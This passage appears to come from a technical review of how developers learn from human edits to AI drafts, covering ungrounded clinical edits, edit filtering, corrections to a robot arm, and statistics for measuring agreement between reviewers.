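The results for imitation fit the theory. Training on thorough edits to summaries cut the cost almost in half, while training on partial edits barely helped. Preference training was less sensitive to partial edits, but on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training. Models trained with the preference loss, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repeats before scoring.

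The last row is the paper's main proposal, a late ensemble. The developer trains several models on the same edits, tries each on real requests, and increasingly uses whichever has the lowest edit cost so far, with an allowance for models that have had few trials. Misra and colleagues judge each method by its worst case, the largest gap between it and the best method in the same setting. The late ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap, at 0.159, compared with 0.577 for imitation and 0.870 for preferences. However, adding the two losses together gave 0.161, too close to distinguish from the late ensemble with only three runs per setting. The late ensemble was also never the best method in any setting, because it uses weaker models for some requests. Its ranking held when a different language model played the user at test time, with a worst-case gap of 0.086, compared with 0.096 for the summed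 losses.

A developer who can train only one model should probably start with the combined loss. Choosing among several models can protect against future users differing from past ones. Neither conclusion has support from human users yet, because the evidence comes from simulated users who edited to satisfy preferences about writing and always checked the draft.

### Corrections that only need to be improvements

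The idea that a correction can be useful without being ideal is older than language models that write emails. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems such as search engines, where users improve on a result but rarely find the best one. They called this coactive learning, and measured the quality of a correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

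U(correction) − U(output) ≥ α × (U(best) − U(output)) − ξ

U is how useful a result is to the user, and ξ allows for corrections that fall short of the standard or make the result worse. If the draft email is worth 2, the edited one 5 and the best possible one 10, the edit achieves 3/8 of the possible improvement, so it meets the standard for any α up to 0.375. The system receives only the result the user started with and the one they ended with, not these values.

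The system represents each output as a list of feature scores and gives each feature a weight. After a correction, it adds the corrected version's scores to the weights and subtracts those of its own output. Suppose the features of an email are "right hour" and "pleasantry", and both weights start at 0. The draft scores (0, 1) and the edit scores (1, 0), so the weights become (1, −1). The system then produces the output with the highest weighted sum of scores, which is an email with the right hour and no pleasantry.

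Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible output is at most:

(sum of ξ) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

R is the maximum size of the features, and ‖w*‖ is the size of the weights that describe the user's true taste. If every correction meets the standard, the first term disappears, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit. If each correction makes only half as much improvement, the limit doubles, and it takes four times as many rounds to bring it back down. Small repairs are enough, but they make learning slower. If corrections keep falling short of the standard, the first term doesn't shrink with more rounds.

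This works because the user always corrects the system's latest best attempt, whereas a fixed archive contains edits to an old model's drafts. The proof also assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of known features, which suits a search ranking better than a piece of writing.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the main assumption on the Google searches of 16 students answering ten questions. They moved every result a student clicked to the top of the list, and five other people ranked the results by relevance. By their rankings, the new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining queries gave no correction, because the student clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicks remained informative when the researchers secretly showed some students the results in reverse order.

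### Writing down what the user wants

Each of these methods changes the model. Gao and colleagues instead leave the model alone and use edits to write instructions for it:

1. The user edits a draft. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, a language model compares the two versions and writes a short explanation, such as "brief, no small talk".
2. The system stores the explanation with a numerical summary of the request.
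3. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past requests, merges their explanations into one, and adds it to the prompt.

When an edit is very small, the system stores the description of the user's preferences that it used to write the draft. Inferring preferences from such a small edit would wrongly suggest that the user has none, when the draft had already satisfied them.

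The approach lets one model serve millions of users, each with their own instructions. The developer doesn't have to repeat safety tests on millions of modified models, and users can read and correct what the system has inferred. Gao and colleagues tested the approach for 200 rounds on each task, with GPT-4 acting as the user. It led to less editing than the methods they compared it with, and the descriptions it inferred were similar to the user's hidden preferences.

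That test was favourable, because every edit came from a preference that fits in a few words. Changing 2 pm to 3 pm doesn't express a preference, but a system that looks for one might record that the user likes meetings at three. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4, the simulated user, to edit a draft, it always made changes, even if the draft already satisfied its preferences, so they added a step in which it first decided whether any edit was necessary.

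### Edits that the model could not have made

All these methods assume that a better model could have produced the edited text. Suppose the manager also adds "I've booked room 4" to the email, after arranging the room by phone. The model's input doesn't mention a room. If the developer trains by imitation, the model learns to invent room bookings, because it can produce this sentence only by guessing. Preference training has the same problem, because the version with the room is the preferred one. The cost method penalizes every draft for leaving out a detail that no model could have known.

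Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of AI-drafted clinical notes contain such an edit, based on 30,000 encounters across more than 50 specialties in the United States. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that the input didn't support. One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 20 encounters by hand and confirmed 80% of the cases, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). Because the sample is so small, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 33% to 52%, and the calculation leaves out any notes that the language model wrongly passed. Even at 33%, a third of the notes could teach a model to write things its input doesn't support.

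Throwing away every affected note would waste the good edits in it. Jeong and colleagues therefore divide each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single purpose. The revised email would have three: deleting the pleasantry, correcting the hour and adding the room. They then classify each atomic edit in three ways:

| Question | Categories | Examples from clinical notes |
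|---|---|---|
| Does it change the medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin"; a paragraph becomes bullet points |
| Does the model's input support it? | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis from an earlier note; adding a lab result that the model never saw |
| Would most clinicians make it? | Global or personal | Correcting which unit a patient went to; spelling out abbreviations |

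The second question applies only to clinical edits. An ungrounded edit may be correct, and may well be the most valuable change in the note for the patient, but this model could learn to make it only by stating things its input doesn't support.

### Building a dataset and a filter

The clinicians' real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. For 5,821 admissions, they had three small open models summarise the hospital stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the facts in a summary written by the patient's own clinician, and edited it again to match that summary's style. The facts added in these edits therefore come from real clinicians, and some of them don't appear in the earlier notes.

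The nurse practitioners who checked 25 of these edits found all of them reasonable. However, the edits are extensive. Drafts from one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, grew from an average of 107 words to 305. Few busy clinicians would triple the length of a note, and Jeong and colleagues don't claim that their edits reflect normal working conditions.

The filter uses GPT-5.5 to read the draft, the edited version and all the earlier notes, list the atomic edits and classify each one. It then undoes the unwanted edits by removing additions, restoring deletions and reversing substitutions, and repairs any broken grammar. In the email, this would remove the room and keep the other two changes. One version of the filter undoes only ungrounded edits, and a stricter version also undoes personal ones. Both require the developer to store everything the model saw when it wrote the draft, because that input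 is needed to judge whether an edit is grounded.

### What training on raw and filtered edits did

Jeong and colleagues trained the three models by imitation on raw edits and on filtered ones. They measured how well new summaries matched the medical terms in the clinician's summary, and how well the earlier notes supported what the new summaries said. Before measuring the match, they removed unsupported facts from the clinician's summary so that a model couldn't raise its score by guessing them.

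Training on raw edits improved the match for all three models and made all three less faithful to the notes. On a five-point accuracy scale, Gemma 3 4B fell from 2.3 to 2.1, Llama 3.1 8B from 2.9 to 2.0, and Qwen from 3.4 to 1.9. With Qwen, the researchers also varied how many of the ungrounded edits they removed:

| Training data for Qwen | Match with the clinician's terms (0–1) | Claims that the notes support | Accuracy (1–5) |
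|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| Raw edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.38 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 75% removed | 0.38 | 83% | 2.7 |
| All removed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Filtering restored nearly all the lost accuracy and barely reduced match, partly because the test gives no credit for unsupported facts. Developers can still benefit, since a filter that catches only some of the ungrounded edits is better than none. The model trained on filtered edits also wrote summaries about twice as long as the untrained model's (220 words compared with 109), which leaves more room for mistakes.

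Jeong and colleagues found the same problem when they trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves. The models' summaries matched the clinicians' more closely but were less well supported by the notes. Training on an expert's text is risky whenever the expert knows things that aren't in the model's input.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from the trained models with summaries from the untrained ones, for ten admissions, and judged which the notes supported better:

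| Training data | Better than untrained | About equal | Worse than untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but they are enough to support the case against using raw edits. The stricter filter usually improved the match less than the simpler one, so these results give no clear reason to prefer it.

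A likely reason is that the classifier can't reliably recognise personal edits. It agreed with experts on 75% to 80% of decisions about whether the notes supported an edit, and on 18 of 24 about whether an edit was clinical. It agreed on only 13 of 25 about whether an edit was global or personal. Random guessing would have done about as well, because the researchers had chosen a nearly even mix of the two. The experts agreed unanimously on only 16 of those 25 edits, so the category may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently. Filtering out "personal" edits in this study may therefore have removed a somewhat arbitrary set of edits, some of them useful.

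The results also depend on which model classifies the edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 classified and filtered them instead of GPT-5.5, the two models agreed on about 82% of decisions to keep or undo an edit under the simpler filter. Qwen's accuracy recovered to only 2.9, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5.5 did the filtering. GPT-5.5 had also written the simulated edits, which may have made them easier for it to classify. Real clinicians' edits could be harder for both models.

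### Learning from when people intervene

A finished edit doesn't record when the user first noticed a problem, but a physical correction to a robot can. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and move objects and could stop and redirect it at any time. Each record contains the robot's planned path, the moment the person stopped the arm, and the corrected path.

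The corrected path gives preferences much as an edited text does, because the person replaced one movement with another. Wang and Fitzgerald compared the original and corrected paths both as wholes and at 30 matching points. The point-by-point comparison was far better at identifying where the person wanted the object to go.

Wang and Fitzgerald also created preferences from the movement before the person intervened. Their simplest rule assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stopped it. If someone stops the arm after three seconds, its position after one second counts as better than its position after two, which counts as better than its position at three. The rule is wrong when a robot picks up a cup correctly and then heads for the wrong shelf, because it counts the successful grasp as part of the decline. They also tried a rule in which behaviour improves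 to a peak and then gets worse, but it did worse on both of their tests, possibly because the location of the peak has to be guessed.

When used alone, preferences from the corrected path were best for working out the person's goal, and preferences from the steady-decline rule were best for predicting how long it would be until the person intervened. In preliminary runs, the steady-decline rule's predictions were off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point comparison. A model that used both sources did about as well on each test as the better source alone, and it did no worse with people whose corrections it hadn't trained on.

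Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used what the model learned to change how a robot moves, so it is unclear whether people would then need to correct the robot less. They also left out corrections made in the last tenth of a movement, when too little of the planned path remained to compare. Stopping an AI agent partway through a task leaves a similar record, but the timing is informative only if the person was watching. If someone looks away for a minute and then stops the agent, the steps just before the interruption would look worst, even if the mistake came much earlier.

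## Measuring how consistent reviewers are

Training on reviewers' choices, ratings or edits assumes that another competent reviewer, or the same one a week later, would have judged the output similarly. A consistency check tests this by collecting a second judgement on some items, from either a different reviewer or the same one. The same judgements can score very high on one measure of consistency and very low on another, so the choice of measure matters.

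### Four statistics

| Statistic | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any set of categories, as a starting point | Includes matches that happen by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers who sort the same items into categories | Hard to interpret when one category is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, categories or scales, and incomplete data | Has the same trouble with rare categories |
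| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings | Much higher for an average of several reviewers than for one |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same judgement. Suppose two people each compare 100 pairs of emails and make the same choice 73 times. Their agreement is 73%, about the same as among the InstructGPT reviewers. But if each of them picks the left-hand email half the time, they would match on about 50 pairs by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

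kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. The reviewers achieved 46% of the possible improvement over chance. A negative kappa would mean they agreed less often than expected by chance.

Kappa compares two people, so larger groups need an average over every pair of reviewers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) does this for ten physicians, who form 45 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of reviewers at once:

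alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 pairs of emails, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.5 = 0.46, the same as kappa apart from a small correction for sample size. Alpha also works when different people review different items, and it can account for how far apart two judgements are. The usual version for numerical scales squares the difference between ratings, so a disagreement between 2 and 5 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

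The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

Suppose one reviewer rates three drafts 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same draft the same rating, so percent agreement is 0, yet they rank the drafts in the same order. The variance between drafts is 1, the variance between reviewers is 0.5, and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences in generosity and would give 1.

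Researchers often report the ICC for the average of several reviewers, written ICC(2,k), which is higher than for a single reviewer because averaging cancels out some of their differences. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) reports an ICC(2,k) of 0.645 for five people with graduate training in psychology who rated emotional support messages, and describes this as good agreement. The standard conversion to a single reviewer gives 0.645 / (5 − 4 × 0.645), or about 0.27. A developer who plans to have one expert rate each message should use the lower figure.

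*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of what people think of advertising in chatbot answers, reports reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. The researchers repeatedly split all the judgements into random halves and compared the overall preferences from each half. With enough judgements, overall preferences can be very stable even if individual reviewers often disagree.

### Why approval logs look consistent

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 emails. Each approves 950, the same rate as the hurried reviewer who approved 57 of 60. They give the same verdict on 930 emails, or 93%, which looks far better than 73%:

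| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 915 | 35 |
| First reviewer rejects | 35 | 15 |

Because each reviewer approves 95% of the emails, their chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their observed agreement is 0.93, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.26. The second reviewer rejected only 15 of the 50 emails that the first rejected. Two people who approved every email unread would agree 100% of the time, but their kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide 0 by 0.

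In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should act on a remembered preference, two people checked whether the request in each of 400 invented situations was natural and answerable. One approved 397 and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same situations. They agreed on 97.75% of situations, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. They also judged whether the user's preference applied in each situation, and agreed on 99.25%. That is only slightly higher, but kappa was 0.985 because the preference applied in roughly half the situations, which made chance agreement much lower.

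Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when reviewers usually agree, if almost all their ratings fall into one or two categories. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, calls this the prevalence paradox and credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing it in 1990. It affects rating scales too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated the form of AI-written legal summaries. Their ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart, but kappa was −0.11 because almost every rating was a 4 or a 5.

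Some researchers use a different statistic instead. PABAK is 2 × observed agreement − 1. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that falls when one category dominates. For the 1,000 emails, PABAK is 0.86 and AC1 is 0.92. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, prefer AC1 for this reason. They had five experts on European affairs review answers from an Icelandic public information service. Two experts judging whether the same answer was free of invented facts agreed 73.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was −0.21, while AC1 was 0.66.

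When faults are rare, a low kappa doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, but the alternatives can mislead in the other direction. An AC1 of 0.92 does not show that the second reviewer approved 35 of the 50 emails the first one rejected, which a developer who wants to learn about faults needs to know. It is safer to publish all four counts (both approved, both rejected, only the first rejected, only the second rejected) and report agreement on rejections separately.

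Most approval logs don't allow even this, because only one person sees each output. A developer can send a second reviewer all 50 rejected emails and a random 200 of the 950 approved ones, mixed together and without the original verdicts. In this example, the second reviewer would confirm 15 rejections and reject about 7 of the approved emails. That scales up to roughly 35 of all 950 approved emails, so 250 extra reviews produce about the same table as 1,000 would.

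### Designing a check

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, give an unusually full description of a consistency check. Eight people rated how similar two AI answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity first. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, which covers matters such as length and layout. In each round, a reviewer's list contained:

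- 33 or 34 ordinary pairs, from a pool of 90, with three reviewers for each pair
- three of the reviewer's own pairs again, at least 12 items after the original and with the two answers swapped
- two pairs in which both answers were identical
- three pairs that everyone rated, with similar formatting but different content

The researchers spread the special items through the list and never put one first or last. The overlapping pairs measure agreement between reviewers, and the repeats measure self-consistency. The identical pairs have a known right answer, so they can reveal reviewers who aren't reading. Of the 48 ratings of identical pairs, 46 were 5. The other two were 4s that one reviewer gave the same pair, one for meaning and one for form.

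| Type of similarity | Same rating on repeat | Ratings by two reviewers within one point | Alpha between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 84% | 0.61 |

No repeated rating changed by more than one point. The rates of agreement within one point look high partly because the scale is short. Two people picking numbers at random would be that close 52% of the time.

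Reviewers were most likely to repeat their own ratings when judging meaning, but this was also where they agreed with each other least. The sample is too small to treat 19 repeated ratings as reliably more than 16, but the results suggest that each reviewer had a fairly stable idea of what counts as the same meaning, and that these ideas differed. Having several reviewers rate the same items would not have shown this unless each reviewer also rated some items twice.

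The whole list had only 41 or 42 items, so reviewers may have remembered their earlier ratings when they saw the repeats. Each repeat also reversed the order of the two answers, so a changed rating could be due to the passage of time or to the new order. Ghafouri and colleagues define separate measures for consistency over time and consistency under a reversed order. A developer could get both by swapping the answers in only half of the repeats. Separating the two matters more when reviewers choose between answers than when they rate similarity, which should not depend on which answer is on the left.

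When reviewers choose the better of two answers, they should mark identical answers as a tie. If the form doesn't allow ties, they should pick each side about half the time. A reviewer who always picks the left-hand answer is probably clicking without reading.

Reviewers are less likely to repeat a judgement from memory after a longer delay. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs of answers again after three days, they favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all of the other 24 were reversals. Participants were judging answers to their own questions, based on their own lives, so a second person couldn't easily have checked their judgements.

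Self-consistency is also a benchmark for agreement between reviewers. A reviewer who has an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer each time a pair appears, and who doesn't remember the earlier choice, would make the same choice both times 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A second reviewer with the same leanings would also match the first 68% of the time. If the two match much less often, their leanings differ, and averaging more judgements will blend their standards without settling which one the developer wants.

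Agreement estimates are very uncertain when reviewers have only a few items in common. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two people classified the same 40 news articles and agreed on 30. Kappa was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73, a range from barely better than chance to good agreement. If reviewers chose between two equally common labels and agreed 73% of the time, the margin of error for kappa would be about 0.17 with 100 shared items and about 0.09 with 400.

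To measure agreement, developers need to plan in advance for some answers to get more than one reviewer. Einarsson and colleagues used a review queue that prioritized answers nobody had reviewed yet. This covered 449 answers quickly, but only 82 of them got more than one reviewer, and any two experts had just 11 to 22 answers in common. The researchers treat their agreement figures as exploratory.

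### Separating ties from reversals

Percent agreement counts all disagreements equally, but a disagreement is more serious when two reviewers choose opposite answers than when one chooses an answer and the other calls it a tie. Many training methods discard ties, so the second kind of disagreement may leave a developer with one fewer usable pair but won't put a contradiction into the data.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) separated disagreements about whether two answers were tied from disagreements about which was better. Six people judged the same 120 pairs of AI answers without knowing which models had written them, and each saw the answers in a different order. Alpha among five of them was only 0.47, but in 63% of their disagreements one reviewer called a tie and the other chose a side. When two reviewers both chose a side, the kappa between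 them averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.83.

The researchers had dropped the sixth person, whose agreement with the others (0.49) was lower than the others' agreement with each other (0.56). Dropping such a reviewer automatically raises alpha, as discarding outlying scores did in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the check doesn't show that the sixth person was wrong.

Casu and colleagues also used a score that gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and then corrects for chance. Each reviewer scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against the other four. The best AI judge in the study scored 0.32 against all five, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The human scores are needed to interpret the judge's result, which would look poor without them.

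Ties made an even larger difference in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas written by AI systems. Two people gave the same verdict in 44% of comparisons but avoided contradicting each other in 90%. The 90% figure needs some caution because a reviewer who calls every pair a tie never contradicts anyone. A useful report gives both figures and how often each reviewer chose a tie.

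### How much agreement varies

Early projects on chatbot preferences reported moderate agreement between reviewers, including 73% for InstructGPT. For MT-Bench, a 2023 set of questions for comparing chatbots, Han and colleagues cite 63% agreement on the exact verdict and 81% on its direction. They still use these figures as a reference for judging AI evaluators. In *TaP* (2025), people who could choose either answer or a tie agreed nearly 80% of the time.

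Recent figures cover a much wider range. Judgements of persuasiveness are near the bottom. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated 300 AI responses. Correlations and ICCs rise when the outputs differ widely in quality, so a figure this high may be due as much to responses that were easy to tell apart as to careful reviewers.

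Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the best evidence that consistency depends on the task, because the same reviewers did every task. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, classified 100 texts for each of 14 published studies, without a practice round or any discussion of difficult cases. Alpha ranged from −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning.

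| Judgement | Reviewers | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does a text use emotive rhetoric? (Nakamura and colleagues) | 3 PhD students | −0.02 |
| Which argument is more persuasive? (Bamberger and colleagues) | 288 online participants | 0.12 |
| Is an AI answer publishable with minor edits? (Einarsson and colleagues) | 5 subject experts | 0.22 |
| How similar in meaning are two answers? (Qiu and colleagues) | 8 people at a university | 0.33 |
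| Which answer is better, or is it a tie? (Casu and colleagues) | 5 people | 0.47 |
| Is a text about fiscal policy? (Nakamura and colleagues) | 3 PhD students | 0.73 |
| Is a text negative campaigning? (Nakamura and colleagues) | 3 PhD students | 0.87 |

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. The experts on European affairs, judging material in their own field, agreed only 63% of the time on whether an answer was publishable. The judgements developers most want from experts, such as whether work is good enough to use, may be among the least consistent.

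Raw percentages would give a different ranking from alpha. Nakamura and colleagues agreed on 90% of texts when looking for commercial issues, which were rare in the sample, and on 88% when looking for fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.37 for commercial issues and 0.73 for fiscal policy. In all four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

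How far agreement exceeds chance also depends on how chance is calculated. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people gave each item one of four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items. The paper compares this with the 6% expected if everyone picked labels at random, with each label equally likely. But people rarely use all labels equally. If reviewers used two of the labels 45% of the time each and the other two 5% each, all three would agree on 18% of items by chance. The observed agreement would then be about twice the chance level instead of six times.

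### Shared mistakes and different readings

Correcting for chance doesn't reveal mistakes that reviewers share, as when all four reviewers preferred the warm email. To find such mistakes, a developer needs items with a known answer, such as identical pairs or planted errors.

The three specially formatted pairs in Qiu and colleagues' check tested for one kind of shared influence on reviewers. The answers in each pair differed in content but had the same headings, bullet points, and opening and closing phrases. The eight reviewers rated these pairs lower for meaning than ordinary pairs of dissimilar answers (1.75 to 2.50, compared with 2.62), but rated two of the three higher for overall similarity and the third the same. The matching layout seems to have raised the overall ratings, which is reasonable when the question is about overall similarity. But if a developer wanted to know whether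 two answers gave the same advice, reviewers influenced by layout would all be making the same error, and alpha would count it as agreement.

Reviewers can also agree often while interpreting an instruction differently. Suppose one reviewer takes "choose the better email" to mean the more accurate one, and another takes it to mean the shorter one. If the shorter email is also more accurate in 90 of 100 pairs, they agree 90% of the time and kappa is about 0.8. The developer would probably conclude that the instruction was clear. If the next model more often writes short but inaccurate emails, agreement will fall even though neither reviewer has changed. The developer could discover the difference before training by including pairs in which the shorter email is less accurate.

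When agreement is low, rewriting the instructions can help. Nakamura and colleagues had an alpha of 0.27 when they classified whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and guidance on mixed cases, and alpha rose to 0.64 when they classified the same texts again. Part of the gain may have come from writing the new rules together and seeing the texts a second time, so reviewers who were only given the new instructions might improve less.

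## Finding out why reviewers disagree

Agreement statistics show how often reviewers differ, but not why. Suppose both drafts of the meeting email now give the right time, and one draft is warm while the other is short. Two reviewers make opposite choices. At least five things could explain this:

| Cause | What happened | What helps to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reviewer clicked the wrong draft | The reviewer corrects the choice on a second look |
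| No settled opinion | One reviewer saw nothing to choose between and picked a draft to finish the task | The choice changes when the same pair comes back later |
| An opinion formed by the wording | "Which email is nicer to receive?" brought warmth to mind, and "Which email works better?" brought brevity to mind | The choice changes when the question has the same meaning but different words |
| Different readings of the instruction | One reviewer took "better" to mean friendlier, and the other took it to mean quicker to read | Reviewers explain what they were judging |
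| Different values | Both understood the question, and they disagree about how much warmth a client deserves | The difference remains after all the other checks |

A developer who misjudges why reviewers disagree can make the data worse. Adding reviewers will let the majority outvote one person's mistake, but it won't clarify an ambiguous instruction. Clarifying the instruction won't settle a disagreement between reviewers who want different things.

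### What survey researchers found

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026; an earlier version was titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) takes most of these distinctions from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same policy questions months apart gave answers that barely correlated. He concluded that they had no attitude to measure and called their answers non-attitudes. Later researchers found that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results shift sharply when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

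Paul Slovic and other psychologists showed that even when people do have a preference, they often put it together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher rating, much as some of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students favoured opposite replies in the two formats. A "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" also lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing. Such answers, which Ghafouri and colleagues call constructed preferences, contain some information, but it may not apply when the question changes.

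Ghafouri and colleagues class both careless answers and different readings of a question as measurement artifacts. Separating the two is more useful, because careless answers need a second look, while different readings call for a better instruction.

### Tests for each cause

A developer can test whether reviewers have settled opinions by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each reviewer's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and each repeat appearing at least 20 items after the original. In their example, 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250.

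Twenty repeats are enough to detect guessing but not to grade reviewers. A reviewer who chooses between two answers at random has only a 2% chance of repeating 15 or more of 20 choices. But a rule that removed everyone below 15 would also remove about one in five of the reviewers who tend to repeat 80% of their choices.

A changed answer might also mean that the reviewer made a careless mistake the first or second time. Pairs with an obvious winner help check for this, because a reviewer who gets those right is probably paying attention. Asking reviewers how confident they feel is of limited help. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that low-confidence answers from online participants often come from haste or disengagement rather than real uncertainty, though this is based on the researchers' experience and was not measured.

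To test the effect of wording, a developer can ask some reviewers "Is this response helpful?" and others "Does this response assist the user effectively?" This requires no extra judgements, but the answers might differ because the two groups have different tastes. Asking each reviewer both questions, some days apart, rules out that explanation but requires more judgements.

None of these tests shows when reviewers have read the instruction differently. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), people labelled 400 items from Anthropic's public dataset a second time. The two counts of "unhelpful" labels were almost the same (184 and 183), but kappa was only 0.50. For one reply, one person chose "harmful" and the other chose "unhelpful". Both had found fault with it, so a log of only approvals and rejections would have shown them agreeing.

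Interviews can uncover such differences, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest holding 10 to 20 for important datasets. Researchers can also use differential item functioning, a method for finding items on which two groups of reviewers disagree even though they agree on similar items. If a disagreement is stable over time, doesn't depend on the wording and isn't due to reviewers interpreting the item differently, it probably reflects different values.

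### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. One was PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases in which one person had rated very similar material at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. In 71 of the 136, the request or the answer wasn't exactly the same, so a different score could be reasonable. The researchers then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer from the same model differently, and judged the likely cause of each:

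| Judged cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No settled opinion | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

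The table covers only gaps of 15 points or more, because the researchers had excluded smaller ones. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had looked at a different set of 44 cases in which the same person rated identical answers, with no minimum gap. The median gap was 1 point, and three-quarters of the gaps were 6.25 points or less. When different people rated the same answer to the same request, their scores were much further apart, by 35.4 points on average.

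The large gaps may not show that anyone changed their mind, either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but some may have been given together. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model side by side, and identical answers from one model would most easily arise there. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), participants rated both answers and then chose one. Across the whole dataset, the chosen answers scored 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Someone who had to choose between two identical answers might well have moved the sliders apart to mark a winner. Four of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which might come from a slider that the participant never moved.

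The judgements about what causes disagreement are also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with greetings or similar small talk as "no settled opinion", and they count this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful. However, they classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so their method partly produced the pattern.

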